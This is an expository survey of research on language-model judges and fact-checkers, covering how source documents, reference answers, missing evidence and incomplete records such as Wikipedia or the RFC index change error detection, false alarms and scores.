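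Giving a judge the source helps it find some kinds of error but not others. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 error categories by where the evidence for the error lies. The source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average when all the evidence lay outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points when all the evidence was in the output, as with a grammatical mistake. It also lowered the share found in translations from English into German and Russian, perhaps because the judge concentrated on whether the meaning had carried over. With the long documents in one summarisation dataset, balanced accuracy was nearly the same without the source (0.689) as with it (0.700).

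Some results also depend on how the researchers matched a judge's written complaints to the errors that annotators had marked. In their preferred method, a small language model decides whether a complaint identifies the error. By this measure, giving the judge the source raised the share of RAGTruth errors found from 65% to 91%. Another method checks only whether the judge's quotations overlap the marked text, and by that measure the share fell from 95% to 92%. The 95% is not very informative, since a judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap nearly every error in it. But the preferred method may favour the researchers' own conclusion. A second model agreed with over 90% of its decisions on RAGTruth, though no person has checked them. The results below for wrong documents, reference summaries and citations also depend on this matching, but the LLM-AggreFact scores and the F1 scores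 above do not.

### The wrong document

A search tool can also return the wrong document. To imitate this, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source of a different RAGTruth answer, from the same kind of task and of similar length.

| What the judge saw with the answer | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another answer's source | 76% | 20.9 |
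| The true source | 92% | 7.5 |

When given the wrong document, the judge complained more, and some of the extra complaints happened to match real errors, so detection appeared to improve even though the document contained nothing about those errors. Even with the true source, the judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer, which would make it tiresome to use. Pooling three runs inflates all these counts, so they are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how a deployed judge would behave.

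Placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found only slightly, from 92% to 87%. A developer with an unreliable search tool is therefore safer retrieving a few extra documents than a single one that may be wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues found that an answer to another question did much less harm as a reference than an edited, false one. The task may explain the difference. A judge that compares two answers can ignore a reference about something else, while a judge that looks for unsupported statements will find that an unrelated document supports none of them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that irrelevant context hardly changed most judges' scores when they decided whether requests and replies were safe. In those tests, too, the answer did not have to agree with the context.

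### Altered passages

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested judges on answers drawn from sources that were on the right subject but contained a false statement. For each of 275 questions, a model picked one fact that the answer depended on and changed it in every passage that stated it. One question was about how Caitlin Clark's first season affected WNBA attendance, and the rise of 48% reported in the original passages was changed to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, then judged all the answers against the originals.

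The judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that had simply repeated the altered fact. They missed the rest even though they had a sound source and the answers contradicted it on a central point. In 42 verdicts on answers that gave the original fact from the model's memory, the judges never flagged one.

In a deployed system, the judge would often read the same altered passages as the assistant. Both results should then reverse, because 35% would match the source and 48% would contradict it. Selvam and Ghosh did not test this setup, but when Ma and colleagues tested judges on tool calls, the judges did follow references with a swapped value.

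The experiment also produced cases like the second-floor reply. Some models noticed a problem in the altered passages and refused to answer, and the judges flagged about a third of these refusals. The automatic labels counted nearly all these flags as false alarms, because the answers had not adopted the false fact. But a refusal can be an error if the original passages answer the question. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 of the apparent false alarms by hand and found that none of them was actually a false alarm.

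Radhika Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested how well two small models labeled claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian when the professional fact-checkers' articles they were given had been damaged. With intact articles, Llama 3.1 8B labeled 80.00% of English claims correctly. Accuracy fell to 55.79% when Shah deleted 40% of the affected sentences, starting with those closest to the claim. Altering details in the same share of sentences did more harm than deleting them, reducing accuracy to 22.11%, and heavier alteration reduced it to 16.84%.

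These figures measure accuracy less well than they seem to, because nearly all the claims were false and none had the label "supported". The score is therefore mostly the share of claims that a model called "refuted". If the edits remove the refutation from an article, a model that follows the article will score low.

Two stronger judges, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, then rated the small models' explanations against the evidence given to those models. Their ratings fell more slowly than accuracy, and Shah concludes that such ratings understate the damage. The slower fall is partly due to the rating scale, because three of its five parts concern bias and the scores for political and sociocultural bias hardly changed. The judges also had only the altered articles to check the explanations against.

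Faulty test material can also make a good judge look bad. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, reports a case from a study of Turkish and English. Each Turkish item had a passage, a faithful answer and a wrong answer, with both answers written by a language model. One judge, GLM-5.2, chose the faithful answer in 64% of the Turkish pairs, compared with 96% of the English ones. The low Turkish score persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. It disappeared when a different model wrote the answers, and Ballı at first took this for a real interaction between the model writing the answers and the judge.

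The passages were intact, but a setting had cut off the first model's answers after five tokens. Ballı eventually read the wrong answers and found that 81.0% were cut-off pleasantries such as "Of course", and 12.2% were copies of the supposedly faithful answer. With the setting corrected, GLM-5.2 chose correctly in all 80 sampled cases.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before calculating anything. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one faulty item among n random ones is

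1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 30% of the items have a fault, checking 13 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item. If 10% have a fault, the same chance requires checking 44. When a program makes the wrong answers by changing correct ones, for example by replacing a number, a second program can easily check every item. In a test with 50 sentences, this check caught all 20 cases where the change had failed without raising an error.

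### A correct reference summary beside the article

Developers often have a reference summary to give the judge. Kumar and colleagues tested whether including it always helps, using FRANK, a set of news summaries with a label for each sentence. The judge read 310 summaries containing 320 faulty sentences and 312 correct ones. Each article also came with a human-written summary. Precision in the table is the share of flagged sentences that were faulty.

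| What the judge saw with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.579 |

Without the article, the judge's precision was 0.544, barely better than the 0.506 it would have had by flagging every sentence. With the article, precision rose to 0.739. Adding the reference summary to the article lowered it to 0.579, erasing 82% of the gain. The judge found more of the faulty sentences with both texts than with the article alone, but only because it flagged more sentences overall, faulty or not.

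The reference summary was correct but only one of many possible summaries, so the judge probably flagged facts from the article because the reference left them out, much as GPT-4o had rejected good answers about fire safety. More surprisingly, the judge kept doing this even when it could have checked the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compares the two short summaries because that is easier than searching the article for the relevant passage, but they did not test this explanation.

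Two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores, but all the runs used one dataset and one judge. The experiment also doesn't show whether a better prompt would help. Shi and colleagues found that a reference barely helped their judges until the prompt explained how to use it, so telling the judge that the reference is just one acceptable summary might recover some of the loss.

### Questions with one right answer

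A reference answer had the opposite effect when Kumar and colleagues tested 500 pairs of answers from the question-answering part of HaluEval. Each pair has a correct answer and a made-up one, and the dataset supplies a short text containing the relevant knowledge.

| What the judge saw with the answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | about 78% | 20% | 0.790 |
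| Question | 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
| Question and source knowledge | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
| Question and reference answer | 88% | 4% | 0.919 |

When a question has one right answer, an answer that disagrees with the reference is wrong, so it does no harm that the judge treats every mismatch as an error. The source text contains the same information as the reference, but the judge has to find it and work out what it implies.

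Part of the reference's advantage arises because the correct answers in HaluEval repeat the reference, so the judge was almost certain to accept them. The share of wrong answers flagged is a fairer comparison, and on that measure the reference's advantage was only three points. Giving the judge both the source and the reference produced a balanced accuracy of about 0.90, slightly lower than with the reference alone. The researchers ran this test after their planned ones and repeated it twice with similar results. The test assumes that the reference is correct.

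The row for the question alone contradicts the researchers' prediction that seeing the question would help. With the question, the judge faulted 54% of correct answers, compared with 20% when it saw only the answer. The researchers suspect that the question prompted the judge to recall its own answer and use that as the reference. This is plausible because stored knowledge interfered with grading for many of the judges Lee and colleagues tested. If so, a judge given no reference may still be grading against one that nobody can inspect. However, the two prompts also differed in wording, and adding the question changed little on RAGTruth.

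### Partial sources and required citations

The full source can be long, so Kumar and colleagues tested how much of it the judge needs. They used 166 RAGTruth answers, 33 of which had no errors, and selected the three source sentences closest to each claim in the answer. The selected sentences made up 11% of the source.

| Form of the source | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
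|---|---|---|
| Full source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Most relevant 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except that 11% | 87.0% | nearly three times as many as with the full source |
| Full source with numbered sentences, citation required | 92.2% | 2.88 |

With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found errors almost as well as with the whole source, but it raised slightly more false alarms, so the shortened source missed the threshold the researchers had set. The other 89% is a good example of an incomplete source, since it covers the right subject but lacks the sentences that matter. With it, the judge still found most of the errors but faulted correct statements much more often, because their support was gone. Carelessly shortening a source is therefore more likely to cause false alarms than missed errors, as with the tool calls whose values the judge could not see.

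The citation rule required the judge to name a numbered sentence for each complaint. It removed about 14% of the false alarms and lowered the share of errors found by half a percentage point. The researchers had hoped to remove at least 25% of the false alarms. With only 33 error-free answers, the reduction amounts to about 16 complaints, so the rule needs a larger test. It takes few extra resources, though, and makes a reviewer's work easier because each complaint refers to a particular sentence. The rule probably suits contradictions best, since a judge that finds no mention of a claim in the source has no sentence to cite.

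Telling the judge what counted as an error had a larger effect on false alarms, removing 3.59 per error-free answer when averaged over the possible combinations with the other inputs. The source accounted for all the improvement in finding errors. Asking the judge to restate the source in its own words before judging did not help. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although most restatements were faithful.

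The researchers also tried a checker that doesn't use a generative model. It splits the answer into claims and uses a small model to decide whether sentences in the source support or contradict each one. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found about as many errors as Gemini did when given the source (92.7% and 91.5%) and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it flagged 92% of the correct summaries in HaluEval because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

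### Revising on an uninformed judge's advice

Some systems send the judge's complaints back to the model for revision. A mistaken complaint can lead the model to change something that was right. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which a program, rather than another judge, scored the revised answers. IFEval contains instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a required format, and GSM8K contains arithmetic problems. The table gives the results after one round of revision, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

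| Basis for the revision | IFEval, constraints met | HaluEval, correct answers | GSM8K, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from an uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| An instruction to revise, nothing more | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Complaints from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| The scoring program's report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the uninformed judge's advice was worse than no advice. With it, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, whereas when told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly faulted 185 of the 331 broken constraints. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while changing something else.

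The uninformed judge on IFEval saw neither the user's request nor the constraints, which would be unusual in practice. The researchers therefore ran a more realistic test on 300 responses. The judge saw the request but not the constraints, as if the developer had put them in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8.0 percentage points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same figure.

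The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. On HaluEval, the judge saw the question and lacked only the source, a common setup, and the share of correct answers fell by about four points. But it fell by three points when the model was only told to revise, so most of that loss may come from revision itself. On GSM8K, the instruction alone did by far the most damage, with the model making 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. A model can recheck an IFEval response against the instruction, but it has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation. The researchers think that an unexplained request to revise therefore encourages the model to change a correct answer.

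Over three rounds on the 300 IFEval responses, following the uninformed judge's advice reduced the share of constraints met from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. Acting only on the most serious complaint reduced the loss in a single round from 10.1 percentage points to 3.8.

Giving the judge the missing material prevented most of the harm, but it did not always make the advice useful. With the material, Gemini's advice worked about as well on IFEval as simply telling the model to revise, and on GSM8K it slightly lowered the model's score. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge and had the material, its advice raised scores on all three datasets, by 7.1 points on IFEval, 15.7 on HaluEval and 5.7 on GSM8K. Without the material, Haiku's advice lowered scores on all three.

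## Claims checked against evidence that does not mention them

A developer can check a summary against the article it summarises, but checking a biography that a model wrote from memory requires choosing an outside source, such as an encyclopedia. That source will not mention some of the biography's details, whether they are true or false. The same set of texts can score above 95% or below 40%, depending on how the fact-checker counts these missing details.

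### Scoring a text claim by claim

A long text usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on all of it isn't very informative. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, proposed checking each piece of information separately. In their method, usually written FActScore, a language model first splits the text into "atomic facts", which are short sentences with one piece of information each. A person or a judge then checks each fact against a chosen source. The score for a text is

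score = number of facts that the source supports / number of facts in the text,

and a system's score is the average over all the texts it did not decline to write.

The original study used biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelance fact-checkers compared the facts in each biography with the English Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. ChatGPT, which wrote about 35 facts per biography, scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

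To cut the cost, Min and colleagues also tried a judge that received one fact and five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and decided whether the fact was true. Without the passages, ChatGPT was a very lenient judge. It scored InstructGPT, another OpenAI model of the time, at 82.1%, while the fact-checkers had scored it at 42.5%. With the passages, its estimate fell to 47.6%. In most of its remaining mistakes, it approved unsupported facts. In 21 of 30 mistakes that the researchers examined, the passages held no direct evidence about the fact.

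When given no source, Kumar and colleagues' judges erred in the other direction, perhaps because their prompt listed kinds of error to look for, while this judge only had to answer "True or False?"

### True facts that Wikipedia omits

FActScore checks each claim in a text against a source, so a true claim that is missing from Wikipedia lowers the text's score. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 random claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that fact-checkers had marked "not supported". Three were true. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Wikipedia did not mention but Google Books listed.

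The sample is very small, so the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 30 is wide, from about 2% to 27%. The label "not supported" also covers both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts that it doesn't mention, and the paper doesn't give the split for these 30. If Wikipedia contradicted half of them, the 3 true facts would be 20% of the 15 that it didn't mention.

Suppose a biography contains 40 claims and the source supports 30 of them, for a score of 75%. If one of the other ten is true, the real figure is 31/40, or 77.5%. If five are true, as might happen with an obscure person, it is 35/40, or 87.5%. In general, if s is the share of claims that the source supports and t is the share of the remaining claims that are true,

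true share = s + (1 − s) × t.

The correction is largest for the lowest scores. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. If a tenth of the unsupported claims about the rarest people were true, the 16% would become about 24%. At the top of the confidence interval it would be about 39%, still less than half the score for the most frequently mentioned people. Omissions in Wikipedia therefore probably explain only part of the drop, and the early ChatGPT seems to have produced many false claims about rarely mentioned people. If a newer model produced fewer false claims, a larger share of its unsupported claims would be true.

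Some true facts also lower the score because they depend on an unsupported fact. The fact-checkers marked these "irrelevant" and did not check them. In one biography, they found no support for the claim that a singer had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, so they marked the claim that it is a television show as irrelevant. The published percentages show that irrelevant facts still count in the score's denominator. They made up about a tenth of ChatGPT's facts.

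Support can also exist but be hard to find. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" facts and found that three were mislabeled, typically because the information was not on the person's own page. For example, the page on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among the paper's staff, but his own page doesn't mention the job. The automatic judge would have missed this too, since it searched only the person's own page. In another of the 30 cases, Wikipedia was wrong.

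Wikipedia would not get a perfect score either if checked the same way. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci et al., 2025) compared biographies of 1,485 people, including everyone from the FActScore study, with the openly accessible sources they cite. In the analysed part of the data, the sources did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body of the articles. Many of the articles rely heavily on books or paywalled articles, so a good share of these claims are presumably true, but the study measured only support. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. In a pilot with 160 claims, it agreed with people only moderately well, about as well as they agreed with each other.

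### Supported, refuted or not enough information

A fact-checker can avoid treating an omission as an error by adding a third verdict. The dataset *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach for 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by rewording and altering sentences from Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or, if no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle it, "not enough info".

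The last two labels can be hard to tell apart. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough info" for the claim that Shakira is Canadian, even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can have two citizenships. A statement that Canada had denied her citizenship would have been explicit enough to refute the claim. By contrast, they count the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai as refuted by a sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island, since an island can't belong to both groups.

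The "not enough information" label also depends on how hard someone looks. The researchers advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. In that time, the annotators found 72% of the evidence that expert annotators found without a suggested limit. The researchers still judged only 4 of 227 labels to be wrong, but a judge with a poor search tool could easily return "not enough information" when its source contains the evidence.

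In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) turned the caution about Shakira into a fixed rule. They had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. They then sampled articles, and a small judge, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. The judge's prompt includes the sentence "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." A claim that a school opened in 1920 is judged "refuted" if the evidence gives 1850, but "insufficient" if the evidence gives only the school's location.

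Saeed and Razniewski argue that without this rule a judge would mix up the two cases and report far too many false claims. This is plausible, because Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged more problems when given an unrelated document than when given none. But Saeed and Razniewski do not report a run without the rule, so the size of its effect is unknown.

The available figures concern mistakes that remained despite the rule. A program looked for phrases such as "does not mention" in the judge's explanations of its "refuted" verdicts and changed those verdicts to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of them. The program could catch only mistakes that the judge's own explanation revealed, and a human check suggests that there were more. The annotator disagreed with 6 of 33 "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 3 of 10 based on other websites. (The published totals for the first group don't quite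 add up, since the annotator apparently agreed with 27 of these verdicts but found only 24 claims refuted in the whole sample.)

### How omissions change a score

With three verdicts, a developer can report separately how many claims the evidence addresses and how many of those it supports. Saeed and Razniewski did this for a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles. Wikipedia had an article on 567 of the subjects. In GPT-5-mini's articles on those subjects, the judge found 68.4% of the claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% neither. The next table shows three ways to turn these results into a score. The last score is 68.4% multiplied by 0.567, the share of subjects with a Wikipedia article.

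| Treatment of claims without evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 97.1% |
| Count them as failures if Wikipedia has an article on the subject | 68.4% |
| Count them as failures in all 1,000 articles | about 39% |

Whether claims without evidence are left out or counted as failures also affects comparisons between models. On separate samples of 1,000 articles each, GPT-5-mini scored 97.8% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.1% when the researchers left these claims out. When the claims counted as failures, the scores fell to 78.6% and 64.5%, and GPT-5-mini's lead grew from 3.7 points to 14.1. Llama may have made more things up, or it may have written more about details that Wikipedia omits.

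The researchers favour gaps in Wikipedia as the explanation for unsupported claims. The share of supported claims fell from 94% in articles one link from the starting subject to 56% in articles six links away, but the share of refuted claims never rose above 2%. They conclude that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the evaluation can't verify the model's knowledge of them.

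This conclusion is too strong. If a model invents a detail about an obscure subject, Wikipedia will rarely contradict it, so the invention also ends up among the claims without evidence. If all the judge's verdicts are right, the share of correct claims in the random sample could be from 68.4% (if every claim without evidence is false) to 98.9% (if every one is true).

A missing detail is stronger evidence against a claim when the source was more likely to include it. Min and colleagues reasoned this way about PerplexityAI's claim that *Cleopatra* (1934) was one of the actress Julia Faye's notable films. They classed it as a contradiction because Faye's Wikipedia page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her. A page about a film usually lists its main cast, so the omission does count against the claim, but the LLMpedia rule would still class it as "insufficient".

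The table below shows three invented cases with 100 claims each. In each case, the source contradicts 30% of the false claims and doesn't mention the other 70%.

| Case | True claims | Share of true claims in the source | Unmentioned and true | Unmentioned and false | Unmentioned claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person, careful model | 80 | 90% | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| Obscure person, careful model | 80 | 40% | 48 | 14 | 77% |
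| Obscure person, careless model | 30 | 40% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

When a source on an obscure person omits a claim, the omission is weak evidence about whether the claim is true, so the chance that it is true depends mostly on how reliable the model is. A developer therefore can't apply the 10% that Min and colleagues found for ChatGPT to a 2026 model. Someone would have to search for evidence on a sample of the new model's unsupported claims, which is much less work than checking all of them.

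### Verdicts when the evidence is withheld

A judge that can answer "not enough information" must still recognise when the evidence is insufficient. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested this by removing the evidence for 300 claims. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. Annotators had recorded the evidence for each claim as questions and answers, and had given the claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information or conflicting evidence.

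The researchers made two packets of equal size for each claim, each with at least eight passages. The "sufficient" packet mixed the annotators' answers with passages written for other claims. The "withheld" packet contained only passages written for other claims. These passages shared words with the claim, so they looked relevant, but the researchers left out any written for nearly the same claim.

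Two of the judges were versions of the open model Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. The researchers compared them with a setup they call a Tribunal, which can return a verdict only if a quotation supports it.

1. Two copies of a model each propose quotations from the packet that support or refute the claim.
2. A program checks that each quotation really occurs in the passage.
3. An auditor, which is another call to a model, decides what the quotation shows. It isn't told whether the quotation was meant to support or refute the claim.
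4. The program admits the quotation if the auditor's reading matches the proposal and no further rule blocks it. It then derives the verdict from the admitted quotations, and abstains if there are none.

In one version, the 9B model filled every role. In another, the 27B model audited quotations that the 9B model had proposed. A "decided" verdict in the table is any verdict other than "not enough information" or an abstention.

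| Arrangement | Decided, evidence withheld | Of these, matching the annotators' verdict | Decided, evidence sufficient | Right verdicts out of 300, evidence sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 43 | 27 | 203 | 186 |
| 27B judge | 21 | 17 | 146 | 156 |
| Tribunal, 9B auditor | 38 | 28 | 166 | 164 |
| Tribunal, 27B auditor | 25 | 19 | 149 | 153 |

With the evidence withheld, the 9B judge still decided 43 claims. Requiring a quotation reduced this to 38, a difference well within the margin of error. The larger auditor produced a clear reduction, to 25, but the 27B judge decided even fewer claims on its own.

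Between 63% and 81% of the decided verdicts matched the annotators' verdicts, while always answering "refuted" would have matched 35% of the sample. The models may have remembered some of the claims from training, and some of the passages may have been informative even though they concerned other claims. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore count a decided verdict as an error only if it differs from the annotators' verdict. By that count, the 9B judge made 16 errors, the 27B judge 4, and the two Tribunals 10 and 6.

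A quotation can be genuine but unrelated to the claim being checked. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The withheld packet included an answer, written for a different claim, that traced a statement to a prank website named React 365. The 9B models quoted this answer as evidence against the vegan claim, and the 9B auditor accepted the quotation, so the Tribunal returned "refuted". The program could confirm that the quotation was in the packet, but not that it was about the vegan claim. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation.

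### What caution costs

When the evidence was there, the 27B judge was less accurate than the 9B judge because it more often answered "not enough information". It gave that answer for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B judge, and recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72. In total, it judged 156 claims correctly and the 9B judge 186.

One claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had been sentenced to eight months in jail. The evidence described the incident and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, and treated the missing names as a minor gap. The 27B judge rejected it on the grounds that nothing linked the names to the event. The prompt calls for evidence of the whole claim, so some of the lost accuracy comes from the 27B judge applying a stricter standard than the annotators did. Pavlíček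 and colleagues had developed the prompt with the 9B model, and another wording might have suited the larger one better.

The larger judge was also no better at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence. A standard measure of this is d′, from signal detection theory, which here is the z-score of the share of claims a judge decides with sufficient evidence minus the z-score of the share it decides without it. The z-score converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so d′ doesn't depend on how willing a judge is to decide in general. The 9B judge's shares of 67.7% and 14.3% give a d′ of 1.52, and the 27B judge's shares of 48.7% and 7.0% give 1.44. This agrees with the researchers' conclusion that the models differed mainly in how readily they decided. They also cite work on question answering in which larger models were less cautious, so the link between size and caution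 may not hold elsewhere.

Which judge is better depends on how often evidence is missing. Over 300 claims, the 27B judge gave 30 fewer right verdicts with sufficient evidence but decided 22 fewer claims when the evidence was withheld. If w is the share of claims with missing evidence, and every decision without evidence counts as a mistake, the 27B judge comes out ahead when

22w > 30(1 − w), or w > 30/52,

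which is about 58%. This treats a needless "not enough information" as no worse than a wrong verdict. A newspaper that cared more about avoiding wrong verdicts might prefer the 27B judge at a much lower share. Even with sufficient evidence, 28 of its decided verdicts were wrong, compared with 50 of the 9B judge's.

The Tribunals were cautious too. The version with the 9B auditor abstained on 132 claims with sufficient evidence, including 63 that the 9B judge had got right. Some of these abstentions came from rules that were too strict. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the packet contained three figures, all between 8% and 11%. The single 9B and 27B judges both answered "refuted". The Tribunals abstained because one rule blocks numerical comparisons when the claim doesn't state the period.

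A developer can also keep the judge's verdict by default and replace it only when the Tribunal reaches its own. When the evidence was sufficient, this raised the 9B judge's correct verdicts from 186 to 195. When the evidence was withheld, it lowered the judge's score by 5 percentage points, if refraining counts as the correct response. All these figures come from one run per arrangement, with the models' reasoning switched off.

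### Searching the web instead

If Wikipedia doesn't cover a subject, a judge can look elsewhere. In the LLMpedia sample, 433 of the 1,000 subjects had no Wikipedia article. Saeed and Razniewski searched for them on other websites, favouring a list of 133 trusted ones such as encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies, and used up to three pages per subject. They found usable pages for 311 subjects, or 72%. In the LLMpedia articles on those subjects, the judge found 57.6% of the claims supported, 0.6% refuted and 41.8% without evidence either way. Web search helped a great deal, but the judge could still confirm only about 41% of the claims about all 433 subjects (0.72 × 57.6%).

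GPT-5-mini also wrote articles on 1,000 well-known subjects from among Wikipedia's most-edited. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims in these articles, and the other websites supported 76.3%. The search used only the subject's name, so the claim couldn't influence the results, but such a search can miss pages that cover the specific detail. The researchers don't report a score for both sources together.

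Adding more sources doesn't always help. In *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2022) kept the same fact-checking program and changed only its source of evidence: Wikipedia introductions, 77 million scientific abstracts, *New York Times* articles or Google search results. One claim was that water vapour is the main greenhouse gas. The Wikipedia sentences described it as a potent greenhouse gas, so the program answered "not enough info". It answered "supported" when given an abstract that described water vapour as the most abundant and powerful greenhouse gas.

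No source was best for all six sets of claims. The program usually did best with the source closest to the claims' subject. Combining all the sources was generally no better than using that one alone, and was sometimes worse. The program was a small trained classifier, and a current judge might do better with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages.

Stammbach and colleagues also found a way to choose a source without labelled claims. Before giving a verdict, the program scores each retrieved sentence by how likely it is to be evidence about the claim. Sources with higher scores tended to produce more accurate verdicts, and picking the highest-scoring source for each set of claims gave the best results overall. Simple word overlap between the claim and the documents was a poor way to choose a source.

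## Internet standards checked against a record with missing entries

A judge that checks claims against an encyclopedia can answer "not enough information" when the encyclopedia doesn't mention a claim. A missing entry is harder to notice in a register of replaced documents, because any document not listed there appears to be current. A judge that relies on an incomplete register may pass an answer that cites an outdated rule, even when the judge has also been given the newer document. Shah and colleagues measured how often this happens by deleting half the entries from a record of internet standards.

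### How one standard replaces another

The internet's technical standards are published in a numbered series called RFCs ("Request for Comments"), many of them from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The text of a published RFC normally doesn't change, so engineers change a standard by publishing another RFC, which either "obsoletes" the old one or "updates" it. The IETF wiki recommends "Obsoletes" for an RFC that fully replaces another. In *Definition of new tags for relations between RFCs*, Kuehlewind and Krishnan (2026) write that an update never makes the older RFC invalid, and that working groups use the label inconsistently, some only for bug fixes and critical changes and others for optional extensions.

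The RFC Editor, which publishes the series, keeps a public index of these relations with each document's date and abstract. A mailing-list post, *What obsoletes what?* (2024), counted 1,330 obsoleted RFCs in the index. Shah and colleagues drew 48 replacements at random from the simplest cases, in which exactly one current RFC had replaced the old one. They used the index as the answer key, so they needed no annotators.

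Only the "obsoleted by" entry in the index distinguishes a replaced RFC from a current one. If that entry is missing, a program that looks up the old RFC will report that it is current.

### One link and its four test answers

The paper prints one example in full. In July 2011 the RFC Editor published a guide for mobile operators, Koodli's *Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment* (2011), as RFC 6312, but the header carried the wrong number, 6212. A month later the guide came out again as RFC 6342, with a note that it obsoletes RFC 6312 and is otherwise unchanged. The test question is which document specifies the guide as of a given date.

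Each link produces three answers to such a question, and the researchers added a fourth as a decoy, about a different standard. The paper names RFC 6810, which describes a protocol for routers, as one decoy.

| Test answer | Document cited | Date in the question | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312 | 1 October 2026 | Flag it as replaced |
| Control | RFC 6342 | 1 October 2026 | Pass |
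| Date control | RFC 6312 | Before RFC 6342 existed | Pass |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updates, such as RFC 6810 | After the update | Pass |

The date control detects judges that flag any old document. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as the leading models, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5. The decoy detects judges that flag any document with a newer one beside it.

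For every answer, the judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the abstracts that said one document replaced the other or that named the other document, so the judge usually had to infer the replacement. In the example, the two titles and abstracts are identical and the dates are a month apart. In most conditions the judge also saw one line from a record, such as "RFC6312: status on 2026-10-01: in_force".

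### Why the judge must give the right reason

The judge returned a verdict and a list of findings, each with a reason from a fixed set. The reasons included that a later document had replaced the cited one, that the cited document did not yet exist, and that the answer misstated the cited document's content. A fault counted as caught only if the judge named the cited document and gave replacement as the reason.

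Without this rule, a judge can get credit for a complaint unrelated to the actual error. In the pilot, when Gemini 3.1 Pro was given only the citation, it found fault with all 24 wrong answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

The rule matters even more for correct answers. With both texts and no record, the four judges in the main test objected to 70 of the 192 controls, which cited the current RFC. Only one of the 70 replies claimed that the document was out of date or not yet published. Shah and colleagues suspect that the other objections arose from the questions, because each question gives the old document's title while the control cites a document with a different number and sometimes a different title. If every objection had counted, three of the judges would have appeared to raise false alarms on about two in five controls.

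### What a correct record adds

The researchers compared the judges with a plain lookup, a program that flags exactly the documents the record lists as replaced. With the complete record, the lookup catches all 48 faults and raises no false alarms.

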